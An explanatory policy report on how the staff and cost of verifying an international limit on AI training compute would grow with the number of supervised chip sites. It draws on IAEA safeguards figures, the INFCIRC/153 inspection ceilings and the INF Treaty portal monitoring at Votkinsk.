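# How verification cost grows with the number of supervised AI chip sites

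## What must be verified at an AI chip site, and where do the costs arise?

Developers train an AI model by having computers adjust its internal numbers step by step until its outputs improve. The largest training runs keep thousands of specialized processors, called AI chips, busy for months. More computation has tended to produce more capable and potentially more dangerous models, so several groups of researchers have proposed that states agree to limit the size of training runs, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. No such agreement on AI exists, nor does an inspectorate to check one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP,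 the individual arithmetic steps in a computation) and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Inspectors cannot see these operations, but they can count the chips that perform them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that controls on chips are easier to verify than controls on data or algorithms because chips are physical assets.

Because chips differ in speed, their combined capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip (989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision). Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips, under realistic but optimistic assumptions, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Their draft therefore exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents and requires larger ones to be in declared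 facilities, which are to be few enough to monitor.

Here, a site is any single declared location where AI chips are under supervision. Sites vary widely in size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, which requires large cooling equipment, while 100 of them fit into a 12-metre container. A hub is a site with enough chips, tens of thousands or more, to justify permanent on-site inspectors, and a small site is any site below that size. Harack and colleagues assume, pessimistically, that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. On that assumption, an agreement has to cover small sites as well as hubs.

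### The three checks at a declared site

Inspectors first have to establish that the declared chips are there. The draft by Scher and colleagues has each state submit a register with the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips, and renew it at least every 90 days. In the low-tech scheme in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), inspectors then visit and look for a random sample of the listed chips. Reading serial numbers is quick, but it only proves that a label is present. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers allegedly stood in for machines that had already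 left, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. The paper recommends that inspectors verify the credentials of the people they meet and test whether the equipment runs. A cryptographic check gives stronger proof, because a powered-on chip answers a challenge with a secret key built into it, which a dummy with a copied label cannot do. This takes more time per chip, so the cost of this first check depends a good deal on how sophisticated a deception inspectors expect.

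The second check is that no chip leaves unnoticed. Diversion, the removal of chips from a supervised site without permission, is harder to spot because chips also leave for ordinary reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips at a US supercomputing center in which about 0.45 percent needed physical replacement each year. At that rate, a site with 2,000 chips replaces nine a year, and a hub with 100,000 replaces 450. Scher and colleagues handle these removals by requiring the state to announce each planned transfer 14 days ahead and allowing inspectors to watch it. They count a broken chip as working until the inspectorate has certified its destruction.

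A count shows only which chips were in the building that day. A chip can be removed afterward and returned, or replaced with a borrowed one, before the next visit. Where routine visits would be too infrequent to catch this, Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras aimed at the chips and "portal" monitoring, in which everything that enters or leaves passes through a few jointly watched doors. They model this on the START treaty on strategic nuclear arms, which had such arrangements.

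Third, inspectors have to know that the chips that stay in place do no forbidden work. Counting chips can't show this, because the same chips that answer users' questions can generally also train a model. One approach, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, is to have the operator log what its chips did. The inspectorate re-runs part of the logged work on computers that both parties trust, and the operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. Another approach is to wire the chips into small groups, for example of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections impede large training runs, which have to exchange a lot of data between groups, but can still carry the text that a finished model produces. A third approach is to measure power draw while an inspector reviews the code, and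 later check only that the power draw still looks the same.

These methods are less ready than counting. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that, until research makes substantial progress, it will remain possible to circumvent both the features built into chips and the devices attached to them. Any cost estimate for the third check is therefore much less certain than one for the first two. The fallback in the meantime is to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify well enough, as *Article VII* of a related treaty draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires. Inspectors or approved instruments must then keep confirming that the chips stay off, which is cheap to verify but expensive for the chips' owners.

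Finding undeclared sites, where someone keeps AI chips in breach of the duty to declare them, is a separate task from verifying declared ones. Baker and colleagues also separate the verification of declared computing from the search for hidden computing. The search relies on satellite images, electricity records, sales records, informers and intelligence services, none of which requires inspectors to have access to a site. Its costs also differ, because it covers a country rather than a list of addresses. The two tasks are still connected, because diverted chips need a building to run in. A state that is confident of finding hidden buildings can therefore monitor declared ones somewhat less closely.

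### Three ways to watch a site

Continuous presence means inspectors on duty day and night, all year, so the inspectorate also pays for the many nights when nothing happens. Scher and colleagues want something close to this at the start, with inspectors given ongoing physical access to the chips, because they think current chips are too insecure for their use to be checked remotely. An inspector on site can open a rack, follow a cart to the loading bay or ask why a hall has gone quiet.

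In periodic inspection, inspectors visit a site at intervals, either on a schedule or at random, and may announce the visit in advance or come at short notice. Under the procedure Avellar and Grunewald set out for export controls, the operator first sends its inventory, a floor plan and the names of the staff who will act as guides. Inspectors then check a random sample of chips against the inventory, take photographs stamped with the time and place, and write a report on every discrepancy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which does comparable work with nuclear material, measures inspection effort in field days. A field day is a calendar day that one inspector spends on verification away from the office. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but says that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

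Remote monitoring covers the time between visits with cameras, seals and sensors that send their data to the inspectorate. The IAEA already uses cameras in housings that show signs of tampering. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of remote video as "medium" and that of on-site inspection as "high", mainly because the operator might replace the live picture with a synthetic one. Their remedies all add equipment: cameras placed in view of other cameras, hardware keys that sign each camera's pictures, and laser scanners that form an invisible fence around the guarded racks, so that a forger has to deceive two kinds of instrument at once. They give a higher rating to another remote method, in which a chip responds to a signal from a server at a known location and the response time limits how far away the chip can be. This method needs no inspector or camera, but it works only for chips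 that are installed and connected, not for chips in crates.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest combining the methods, with delay measurements as a constant first check, video as periodic confirmation, and in-person visits for high-risk cases or when something looks wrong. Continuous on-site presence supported by sensors suits a hub, while remote monitoring suits a small site, with occasional visits to check what the monitoring can't show.

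### Where the money goes

A simple model is enough to see how the bill depends on the number of sites:

Total yearly cost = central costs + (number of sites × fixed cost per site) + (number of chips × cost per chip) + (number of visits × cost per visit)

Central costs arise once, however many sites there are. They include the chip register, the headquarters staff, and the trusted computers on which inspectors re-run logged work. Avellar and Grunewald have published an estimate for one central item, the network of servers that measures signal delays. They put it at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million for the software on the chips.

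The fixed cost per site covers what a site needs because it is a separate place, such as door monitors, a secure data line, meters on the power supply and an initial survey of the building. It also covers round-the-clock staffing, since someone has to be at the door at all hours whether the site holds 2,000 chips or 20,000.

Tamper-proof enclosures around servers, which Baker and colleagues list among the devices still to be developed, are one cost that grows with the number of chips. Serial-number checks also cost more as chips are added, but not proportionally, because inspectors who draw random samples do not need ten times the sample for ten times the chips. Each visit adds the cost of travel, days on site and writing the report. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, and a remote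 location would sharply raise the cost of a visit.

Suppose a country has 200,000 chips, either in 10 hubs of 20,000 or in 100 small sites of 2,000. Assume that central costs are $10 million a year and that verification also costs a fixed $1 million per site, $50 per chip and $50,000 per visit. These are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and they don't come from any inspectorate's actual spending.

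| Yearly cost in millions of dollars (illustrative) | 10 hubs, 12 visits each | 100 small sites, 12 visits each | 100 small sites, 120 visits in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central costs | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sites | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Chips | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Visits | 6 | 60 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 180 | 126 |

With ten times as many sites, verification costs five times as much if inspectors visit each site as often as before, and three and a half times as much if the total number of visits stays the same. Only the second term has to grow tenfold. The fourth term, which depends on the number of visits, grows tenfold only if every small site gets twelve visits a year, as every hub did.

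Even the second term grows tenfold only if a small site costs as much to equip and staff as a hub, which is the weakest assumption in the example. A building with one server hall and two doors needs fewer cameras than a campus. If equipping and staffing a small site cost $100,000 a year, the middle column would fall from $180 million to $90 million, and the right-hand column to $36 million, the same as the cost of the 10 hubs. Most of the disagreement about few large sites versus many small ones is therefore about how far the fixed cost falls as a site shrinks and how many visits a small site can do without.

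The 10 hubs and the 100 frugal small sites cost the same in total, $36 million, but inspectors visit each hub every month and each small site only about once in ten months. The same money may therefore buy a much lower chance of detecting a violation at the small sites. A fair comparison must hold three things equal. The goal quantity is the smallest number of diverted or misused chips that the inspectorate must be able to detect. The detection probability is the chance that it notices a violation of that size within a stated time, and the detection time is the longest delay the agreement allows between a violation and its discovery.

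If the goal quantity is 1,000 H100-equivalents, removing that many from one hub of 20,000 leaves a gap of 5 percent in a single building. Taking 10 chips from each of the 100 small sites adds up to the same amount, but 10 is barely more than the nine chips that a site of 2,000 loses to ordinary faults in a year. The goal quantity therefore has to apply to all of a country's sites together. If inspectors apply it to each site separately, the total that could be removed without detection grows with the number of sites.

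The detection time depends on the goal quantity. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips need two years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, 1,000 chips need about 12 days and 100 chips about four months, once they are installed elsewhere and running. Monthly visits could easily come too late to catch a theft of 1,000 chips, but they would give inspectors several chances to notice a theft of 100. The question is how staff, equipment and money change with the number of sites when the chips, the goal quantity, the detection probability and the detection time stay the same.

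## How much effort does the IAEA spend per facility, and how does it grow?

The IAEA has for decades checked nuclear material in plants that other organizations own and run, and it publishes how many visits and field days this takes. The IAEA says its safeguards verify that states use nuclear material and technology only for peaceful purposes. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons must declare all its nuclear material and let inspectors check the declaration. According to *Efficiency of IAEA Safeguards Implementation and Innovation* (Cooley, Khlebnikov and colleagues, 2022), inspectors look for diversion of declared material, misuse of declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities. Inspectors under an AI chip agreement would have much the same tasks.

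The IAEA's counterpart to the goal quantity is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state could make a first nuclear bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium). At the end of 2023, about 236,000 significant quantities were under safeguards.

IAEA inspectors make three kinds of visit. In an inspection, they compare the operator's records with the material in the building. In a design information verification, they confirm that the plant still matches the drawings the state submitted. Complementary access lets them into other places, under an additional protocol that most states have accepted. The IAEA counts all three as "in-field verifications", which are called visits below.

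These figures cover few facilities in the nuclear-weapon states, which greatly limits their use as a guide to AI. The treaty recognizes China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states and does not oblige them to accept comprehensive safeguards. They offer a few facilities voluntarily, but according to *Safeguarding a Nuclear Energy “Boom”* (Findlay, 2025), the IAEA typically devotes few resources, if any, to these. China had 30 reactors under construction in August 2024, and none will come under safeguards. An agreement on AI chips would make little sense without inspections in the United States and China, so it would have to start with states where the IAEA does little inspection.

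### The average nuclear site

The IAEA overview of 2023 gives figures for sites, visits, field days, staff and money, all for the same year. It counts 1,367 "nuclear facilities and locations outside facilities". Findlay divides these into 724 facilities, such as reactors, fuel plants and stores, and 643 accounting areas for places with small amounts of material, such as university laboratories. The term "nuclear site" below covers both kinds. Inspectors carried out 2,324 inspections, 676 design verifications and 136 complementary accesses, for a total of 3,136 visits.

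| 2023 | Total | Average per nuclear site |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 3,136 | 2.3 |
| Field days | 14,302 | 10.5 |
| Safeguards staff | 848 | 0.6 |
| Regular budget | €162 million | €118,500 |
| Regular budget plus extrabudgetary funds | €190 million | €139,000 |

A visit takes 4.6 field days on average, which could be two inspectors for a little over two days. The regular budget works out to about €11,300 per field day, or €51,700 per visit. These figures are far higher than an inspector's daily pay and travel because they also include the work that supports the visits. In 2023 the agency collected 1,165 samples and bought 1,768 satellite images, and its analysts had to evaluate the results for every state.

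The worked example in the previous section assumed $50,000 per visit, plus separate headquarters and site costs. The IAEA's average of €51,700 per visit is about the same, but it already includes those other costs. One extra visit to a nuclear site must therefore cost the agency much less than that, and a chip inspectorate with the same cost structure could afford more visits than the example allowed.

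An undated IAEA brochure mentions a core group of over 275 inspectors. If the same number worked in 2023, the department employed two other people for each inspector. The brochure also mentions more than 14,000 days in the field, or about 50 per inspector a year. Planners who assume that an inspector spends 200 days a year at AI chip sites are assuming four times that rate. Inspectors who live next to a hub might reach 200 days, but those who fly out from a headquarters probably would not.

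The latest counts show slightly fewer visits per site. The IAEA reports over 3,150 visits to more than 1,380 nuclear sites in 2024, or about 2.3 per site, roughly the same as the year before. For 2025, Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives nearly 3,000 visits. Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic-language news report on the agency's annual statement, gives the same number of visits and more than 1,400 sites, or about 2.1 visits per site. Massimo Aparo, the head of the safeguards department, said the agency had done its work that year despite turbulent international events and limited resources.

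### What the average hides

Hardly any nuclear site is close to the average of 10.5 field days a year. Nearly half the entries in the count are accounting areas for small holdings, and one such area can contain several separate places, as Cooley and colleagues note. If each of the 643 areas took one field day a year, the 724 facilities would average about 19 days each.

Individual facilities differ even more. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 highly sensitive plants took 300 field days each. They would make up 1.5 percent of all nuclear sites but use 42 percent of the field days, leaving about 11 days for each of the other 704 facilities. The average across all sites would still be 10.5 days.

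The IAEA deliberately spreads its effort unevenly. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how the agency plans inspections for a state. Analysts work out every route by which the state could obtain material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. They class a route as near term if it takes two years or less, medium term if it takes up to five, and long term if it takes more. The agency sets higher detection goals for short routes and for routes that involve sensitive material such as separated plutonium. A group of specialists then chooses which checks to make at each facility, and how often, to meet those goals. Two plants of the same size can therefore get very different numbers of visits, depending on what they handle and what else the country has.

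Ordinary reactors are among the facilities that need the least inspection effort. Their fuel consists of solid assemblies that inspectors can count, and the material in them is hard to turn into a weapon without another plant to process it. The IAEA used to carry out routine inspections of light-water reactors, the most common type, every quarter. Cooley and colleagues report that it stopped these quarterly inspections in states where it had concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, and that this saved several hundred days of inspection.

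Enrichment and reprocessing plants are at the other end. An enrichment plant raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a reprocessing plant extracts plutonium from used fuel. The material moves through pipes as a gas or a liquid, so someone could draw off a little at a time, and inspectors have to measure flows as well as count objects. At the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, where the IAEA's safeguards plan provides for continuous inspection, the agency has an on-site laboratory so that it doesn't have to fly out many of its radioactive samples.

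The IAEA may inspect a location with only a trace of nuclear material once a year or less. In 2023, 100 of the 190 states with safeguards agreements had a small quantities protocol, which suspends many of the usual checks because there is little or nothing to inspect.

Politics can add a lot to the cost of verification, as it did in Iran. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and extra monitoring in return for sanctions relief. Findlay put the yearly cost of the extra monitoring at €17.1 million in June 2025, including €12.6 million from the regular budget. That share alone equaled the regular budget for 106 average nuclear sites, or for about 15 average states. Most of the difference reflects other governments' suspicions about Iran and how closely they wanted it watched. Relations between the parties could affect the cost of an AI agreement just as much, regardless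 of the number of sites.

### What happened as the number of sites rose

One way to see how effort grows would be to track the IAEA's budget as new sites came under safeguards. Cooley and colleagues give yearly figures for 2010 to 2019, and the overview for 2023 adds a later data point.

| | 2010 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sites | 1,170 | 1,324 | 1,367 |
| Nuclear material (thousand significant quantities) | 172.2 | 216.4 | 235.9 |
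| Regular budget (million euros) | 110.2 | 142.9 | 162 |
| Euros per site | 94,200 | 107,900 | 118,500 |
| Euros per significant quantity | 640 | 660 | 687 |

From 2010 to 2019, the number of sites rose by 13 percent and the regular budget by 30 percent. There are good reasons not to believe the relationship these figures imply, in which doubling the number of sites would more than quadruple the cost.

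The costs are in nominal euros, so part of the increase is inflation. The amount of material also rose by 26 percent over the same nine years, and the cost per significant quantity hardly changed. Because material, sites and prices all rose together, the series does not show whether the amount of material or the number of sites drives the cost.

Changes in single years don't show a clear link between sites and spending either. The number of sites rose by almost 9 percent in 2012 and fell by 4 percent in 2013. Regular spending rose in both years, by about 6 percent and then by 1 percent. If sites directly affected spending, the effect should have been visible in these years, unless the 2012 jump came mostly from how the agency counted its accounting areas.

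The budget is a political decision. Cooley and colleagues attribute its stability to the member states' policy of zero growth. When new facilities come under safeguards and the budget stays about the same, the agency has to take the field days they need from elsewhere. According to the IAEA's report on its revised planning method, the method left the expected number of yearly visits unchanged or reduced it for almost all the states concerned. The agency describes this as consistent with the need to stay within existing resources.

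The number of visits did not grow in proportion to the number of sites either. Findlay's figures for 2012 add up to 2,623 visits and 1,317 nuclear sites. By 2023 there were 20 percent more visits but only 4 percent more sites. Complementary accesses more than doubled, from 57 to 136, as more states accepted the protocol that permits them. Field days, however, fell slightly after 2021, when they totaled more than 14,500 according to Nuclear Engineering International.

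Cooley and colleagues infer that the IAEA became no less efficient, since it covered more sites and more material with a stable budget. This is plausible, but it only follows if inspectors were still as likely to catch a violation in 2019 as in 2010, which nobody can show. Cooley and colleagues also note that attempts to develop a single measure of safeguards effectiveness began in 1979 and never succeeded. The IAEA's ratios therefore reflect what governments have been willing to pay for, and its history doesn't provide the comparison described in the previous section, where the number of sites changes but the detection probability stays the same.

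### The ceilings in the model agreement

The IAEA has a rule that links inspection effort to the size and number of plants. Paragraphs 79 and 80 of INFCIRC/153, the 1972 model text for comprehensive safeguards agreements, limit how much routine inspection a state has to accept. The limits protect the state and its industry, in line with an earlier paragraph that requires safeguards to avoid undue interference in facility operations.

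The rule measures material in effective kilograms, a unit that counts material more heavily the closer it is to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For enriched uranium, the figure is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, so 100 kilograms enriched to 20 percent count as four. The rule applies to the plant's inventory or its yearly throughput, whichever is greater. Effort is measured in person-days. A person-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a facility for up to eight hours, and 300 person-days make a person-year.

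A place with no more than five effective kilograms gets at most one routine inspection a year. Above that amount, the ceiling depends on the type of facility:

- A reactor or a sealed store has a flat allowance of one sixth of a person-year, or 50 person-days.
- A plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 percent has an allowance of 30 × √E person-days, where E is the quantity in effective kilograms, but never less than 1.5 person-years, or 450 person-days.
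- Any other plant, such as one that makes fuel from low-enriched uranium, has an allowance of 100 person-days plus 0.4 × E.

The square root in the second formula favors large plants. A plant with four times as much material has only twice the ceiling. If a state divides a total of E effective kilograms equally among n plants, the ceiling for all of them together is

n × 30 × √(E/n) = 30 × √(n × E),

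which grows with the square root of the number of plants. This holds until the plants are so small that the floor of 450 person-days takes over. With 10,000 effective kilograms in all, the totals are as follows.

| Number of equal plants | Effective kilograms in each | Ceiling per plant (person-days) | Ceiling for all plants (person-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 6,000 |
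| 25 | 400 | 600 | 15,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 450 (floor) | 45,000 |
| 400 | 25 | 450 (floor) | 180,000 |

In this example, the floor applies from 45 plants upward, when each plant has 225 effective kilograms or less. Below 45 plants, quadrupling the number of plants doubles the total, but from 45 upward it quadruples the total. Without the floor, the ceiling for 100 plants would be 30,000 person-days instead of 45,000.

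At 2,000 plants the total falls sharply, because each plant then holds only five effective kilograms and is subject to the rule of one inspection a year. The state would still have 10,000 effective kilograms, enough plutonium for more than a thousand bombs. Such a threshold is safe only if nobody deliberately splits a large stock into small parts. The exemption for clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues has the same weakness, unless the inspectorate also checks how many exempt clusters there are and who owns them.

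The other two formulas give different curves. For reactors, the total rises by 50 person-days with each reactor, starting from the first. For plants with low-enriched uranium, it is 100 × n + 0.4 × E, where n is the number of plants and E is the effective kilograms they hold in total. Like the cost model in the previous section, this adds a fixed amount for each site to a variable amount for its contents. If the plants hold 1,000 effective kilograms in total, the ceiling is 500 person-days for one plant, 1,400 for ten and 10,400 for a hundred. The fixed part accounts for 100 of the 500 person-days with one plant and 10,000 of the 10,400 with a hundred.

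All these numbers are upper limits, and actual effort is far lower. Even if only half of the 724 facilities had the reactor allowance of 50 person-days and the rest had none, the limit would total 18,100 person-days. In 2023 the agency spent 14,302 field days on all facilities and other locations, including visits that were not routine inspections. A field day is not exactly the same as a person-day, but that difference can hardly explain the gap.

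Governments agreed on the square root in the early 1970s to limit the burden on their industries, so it isn't a law of inspection. It has some practical basis, because a larger plant still has one set of books and one main gate. But the formula doesn't include a detection probability, so it can't be used to work out how much more work 100 plants require if inspectors are to be as likely to catch a violation as they would be at one.

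### Which kind of nuclear site does an AI chip site resemble?

If one applied the ceilings to AI, the choice of formula would matter most. For example, the country in the previous section has 200,000 chips, or 200 goal quantities of 1,000 chips each. If one goal quantity counts as one significant quantity of plutonium, the chips correspond to 1,600 effective kilograms.

Under the formula for sensitive plants, ten hubs of 20,000 chips would count as 160 effective kilograms each. That is low enough for the formula's floor to apply, so each hub would have a ceiling of 450 person-days, for a total of 4,500. A hundred sites of 2,000 chips would also have a ceiling of 450 each, for a total of 45,000. Under the reactor rule, the totals would be 500 and 5,000 person-days. These estimates are illustrative and the conversion from chips to plutonium is arbitrary, but under both rules the total grows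 tenfold when the number of sites does. The totals under the sensitive-plant formula are nine times those under the reactor rule.

Chips are solid objects with serial numbers, like fuel assemblies in a reactor, and nobody can divert a fraction of a chip the way they could divert some of a flowing material. Findlay notes that some new reactor designs, in which the fuel flows through the reactor, may need near-real-time accounting and continuous monitoring similar to that at fuel-cycle plants. By that logic, inspectors could treat a hall of installed chips as one of the easier cases, at least when checking that the chips are there.

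Chips can be misused sooner than reactor fuel, however, which is a reason to check them more intensively. Someone who removes fuel from a reactor must process it before using it in a weapon, whereas a diverted chip works as soon as it has power, cooling and a network. By the estimate in the previous section, 1,000 diverted H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. The IAEA classes routes to a weapon that take up to two years as near term and reserves its most intensive checks for them. An inspectorate that followed the same principle would treat chips more like separated plutonium than like reactor fuel.

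It would also have to consider misuse inside the building, which doesn't require removing any chips. To misuse a power reactor, its operator has to change its fueling or operation in ways that inspectors may be able to see, whereas a chip that served users yesterday can take part in a prohibited training run today without anyone touching it. A reactor-like allowance seems reasonable for counting chips and checking that none leave, but probably not for verifying what they do, unless the methods for doing that become much more reliable.

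### Small reactors, together or apart

Nuclear planners face a similar question about a few large sites versus many small ones. A small modular reactor is built in a factory and shipped to the customer. It has a capacity of up to 300 megawatts, compared with about 1,000 or more for a typical large reactor. A customer can install one small reactor in a remote place to supply a mine or a town, or several side by side, for example on the grounds of a former coal plant.

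Nobody knows how many small reactors will be built. The IAEA projections that Findlay cites have nuclear capacity growing from 372 gigawatts in 2023 to between 514 and 950 gigawatts in 2050, with small reactors making up 6 percent of the added capacity in the low case and 24 percent in the high case. Applying these shares to the net growth and assuming 300 megawatts per unit gives about 28 small reactors in the low case and about 460 in the high case. The true numbers would be higher, since many designs are smaller than 300 megawatts and some new capacity will replace old reactors. Some of the small reactors will be in nuclear-weapon states and need no inspection.

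Under the flat allowance in INFCIRC/153, a 1,000-megawatt reactor and a 250-megawatt reactor have the same ceiling of 50 person-days. Replacing one 1,000-megawatt reactor with four 250-megawatt reactors would raise the total ceiling to 200 person-days if each counted as a separate facility. That total would be the same whether the four were on one site or far apart.

The actual work would differ, because travel takes time. When the IAEA decides how often to visit a facility, it considers how close other facilities are, and it tries to settle several questions in one visit. Cooley and colleagues mention an operator who coordinated work at three facilities so that one inspection team could cover them all. They also report that inspectors based at the regional offices in Toronto and Tokyo can conduct twice as many inspection days as they could from headquarters in Vienna, with lower travel costs.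 An AI chip inspectorate could get some of this saving by placing its offices near clusters of small sites.

Travel makes up a larger share of inspection effort at sites that need little work, as small sites probably do. Suppose, for illustration, that 12 units each need two days of work from one inspector and that each trip takes two days of travel. If the units are far apart, the inspector needs 12 trips and 48 days. If they are all in one place, a single trip of 26 days is enough, a saving of 46 percent. If each unit needs ten days of work, the totals are 144 and 122 days, and the saving falls to 15 percent.

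Findlay considers it unclear how many remote small reactors would affect the IAEA's budget compared with several at a single site. One difficulty is that the same design can reduce inspection effort in some ways and make inspection harder in others. Small reactors generally hold less fuel, so they need fewer inspector hours. Some have a sealed core that needs no new fuel for up to 30 years, which would leave few opportunities to remove fuel but would also prevent inspectors from looking at it directly. Some would run without staff on site, which saves the operator money but leaves nobody to let inspectors in. A remote location also makes unannounced inspections difficult.

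Findlay expects that some of these reactors may need continuous remote monitoring. Visits would still be necessary, because the IAEA is legally required to carry out inspections with its own safeguards inspectors. Mass production would also add a place to inspect, since the factory that assembles and seals the reactors needs its own safeguards, as does the transport to the customer. Similarly, if the inspectorate wanted to seal AI servers before they reach a small site, it would need safeguards at the factory and during transport.

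There is too little experience to settle the matter yet. In mid-2025, the only small modular reactors connected to a grid were one in Russia and one in China, neither under safeguards. The comparison with AI chips is also limited, because a sealed reactor might stay closed for decades, while even a small AI chip site has to replace a few failed chips every year. Each time, someone has to open the racks, and the inspectorate has to find out what left the building.

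## What does it take to keep inspectors at a large hub all year?

A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time inspector works about 1,700 of them after weekends, leave, illness and training. Staffing one post around the clock therefore takes 8,760 ÷ 1,700, or about 5.2 people. If inspectors have to work in pairs, it takes about 10.3. A loading dock that opens for ten hours on weekdays needs someone for only 2,600 hours a year, which takes about 1.5 people. The cost of keeping inspectors at a hub all year thus depends largely on how many posts need someone around the clock.

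This arithmetic assumes that the inspectors live near the hub. IAEA inspectors average only about 50 days a year in the field. A chip inspectorate that worked the same way, in eight-hour shifts, would need 22 people to staff one post around the clock all year.

### The posts at a chip hub

Chips leaving a hub have to pass through a gate or a loading dock. An inspector there looks inside vehicles and carts, compares outgoing hardware with the transfers the operator has announced, and holds anything that doesn't match. This work grows with the number of gates and docks in use, but hardly with the number of chips. The operator can reduce it by locking some gates and docks and letting inspectors seal them.

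In the camera room, one inspector monitors the images and the readings from seals, door sensors and power meters, and responds to alarms. If software flags what needs attention, one person at a time can probably do this for a hub of almost any size, so the post is a fixed cost per hub.

Inspectors count chips and check serial numbers during the day, and most of this work comes from hardware that arrives or leaves. At the failure rate of 0.45 percent a year from the first section, a hub with 20,000 chips replaces 90 of them a year. If the operator also renews all the hardware every five years, it swaps another 4,000 chips a year, 44 times as many as fail.

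Specialists also have to review the declared workloads by reading the operator's logs, choosing which jobs to re-run, and following up on jobs that don't match what was declared. More chips mean more logs to read, but a greater variety of jobs also adds work. A hub that spends three months on one approved training run may need less review than a smaller one that rents its chips to a thousand customers.

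The table compares a hub of 20,000 chips, with one gate and one dock, with a hub of 100,000 chips, with two gates and three docks. It assumes four hours of work for each failed chip, half an hour for each chip in a planned renewal, 900 hours of random checks a year at each hub, and three workload reviewers for every 20,000 chips. All these assumptions are illustrative.

| Inspectorate staff (illustrative) | 20,000 chips | 100,000 chips | Grows with |
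|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, day and night | 5.2 | 10.3 | Gates |
| Loading docks, weekdays | 1.5 | 4.6 | Docks |
| Camera room, day and night | 5.2 | 5.2 | Fixed per hub |
| Counting and serial numbers | 1.9 | 7.5 | Hardware turnover |
| Workload review | 3 | 15 | Chips and variety of jobs |
| Head of site, deputy, technician, interpreter | 4 | 4 | Fixed per hub |
| Total, rounded | 21 | 47 | |

A hub with five times as many chips needs a little more than twice as many inspectors. A country with 200,000 chips would need about 210 inspectors if it kept the chips in ten hubs, and fewer than 100 if it used two. The estimates in the workload review row are the least certain because the methods are still immature. If a central office serving many hubs could do that work, the larger hub would need 32 people on site and the smaller one 18.

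Small sites have too few chips to justify permanent inspectors. A site with 2,000 chips would still need ten people to staff one gate and one camera room, which is one inspector for every 200 chips.

### Thirty Americans outside a missile plant

The closest precedent for watching a gate all year is the monitoring of a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Votkinsk plant had assembled three of the banned types, including the SS-20, and it continued to assemble the SS-25, a permitted missile whose first stage was similar to the SS-20's. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, up to 30 American inspectors had the right to live beside the plant and watch its exits day and night for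 up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence but not enter the plant.

The inspectors had to make sure that no SS-20 left the plant disguised as an SS-25. They weighed and measured railcars large enough to hold an SS-20, and later scanned them with X-rays. They could tell the two missiles apart by the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 meters in an SS-20 and 3.07 meters in an SS-25. Eight times a year, they could also choose a missile at random and have its canister opened.

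When inspections began at Votkinsk, a duty officer and three inspectors were on shift at any time, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. Staffing four posts around the clock should take 21 people, but about 30 were on site at once because the compound needed its own support staff. The Federation lists linguists, electronic technicians, physician assistants and chefs among the 23 contractor staff, who worked alongside a few military officers. A nurse who lived there from 1991 wrote that she took 12-hour shifts at the monitors several times a week on top of her medical work.

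The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) assumes that teams of 30 flew in for about three weeks at a time, and counts twice that time as paid, to cover preparation, debriefing and rest. On that basis, keeping 30 people on site meant paying about 60, nearly three times the number the shift arithmetic gives for four posts.

| US costs in millions of 1990 dollars | Votkinsk (Americans inspecting) | Magna, Utah (Americans hosting) |
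|---|---|---|
| Setting up | 45 to 50 | 105 to 110 |
| Each year | 10 to 20 | 20 to 30 |
| US staff per rotation | 30 | 50 to 60 |

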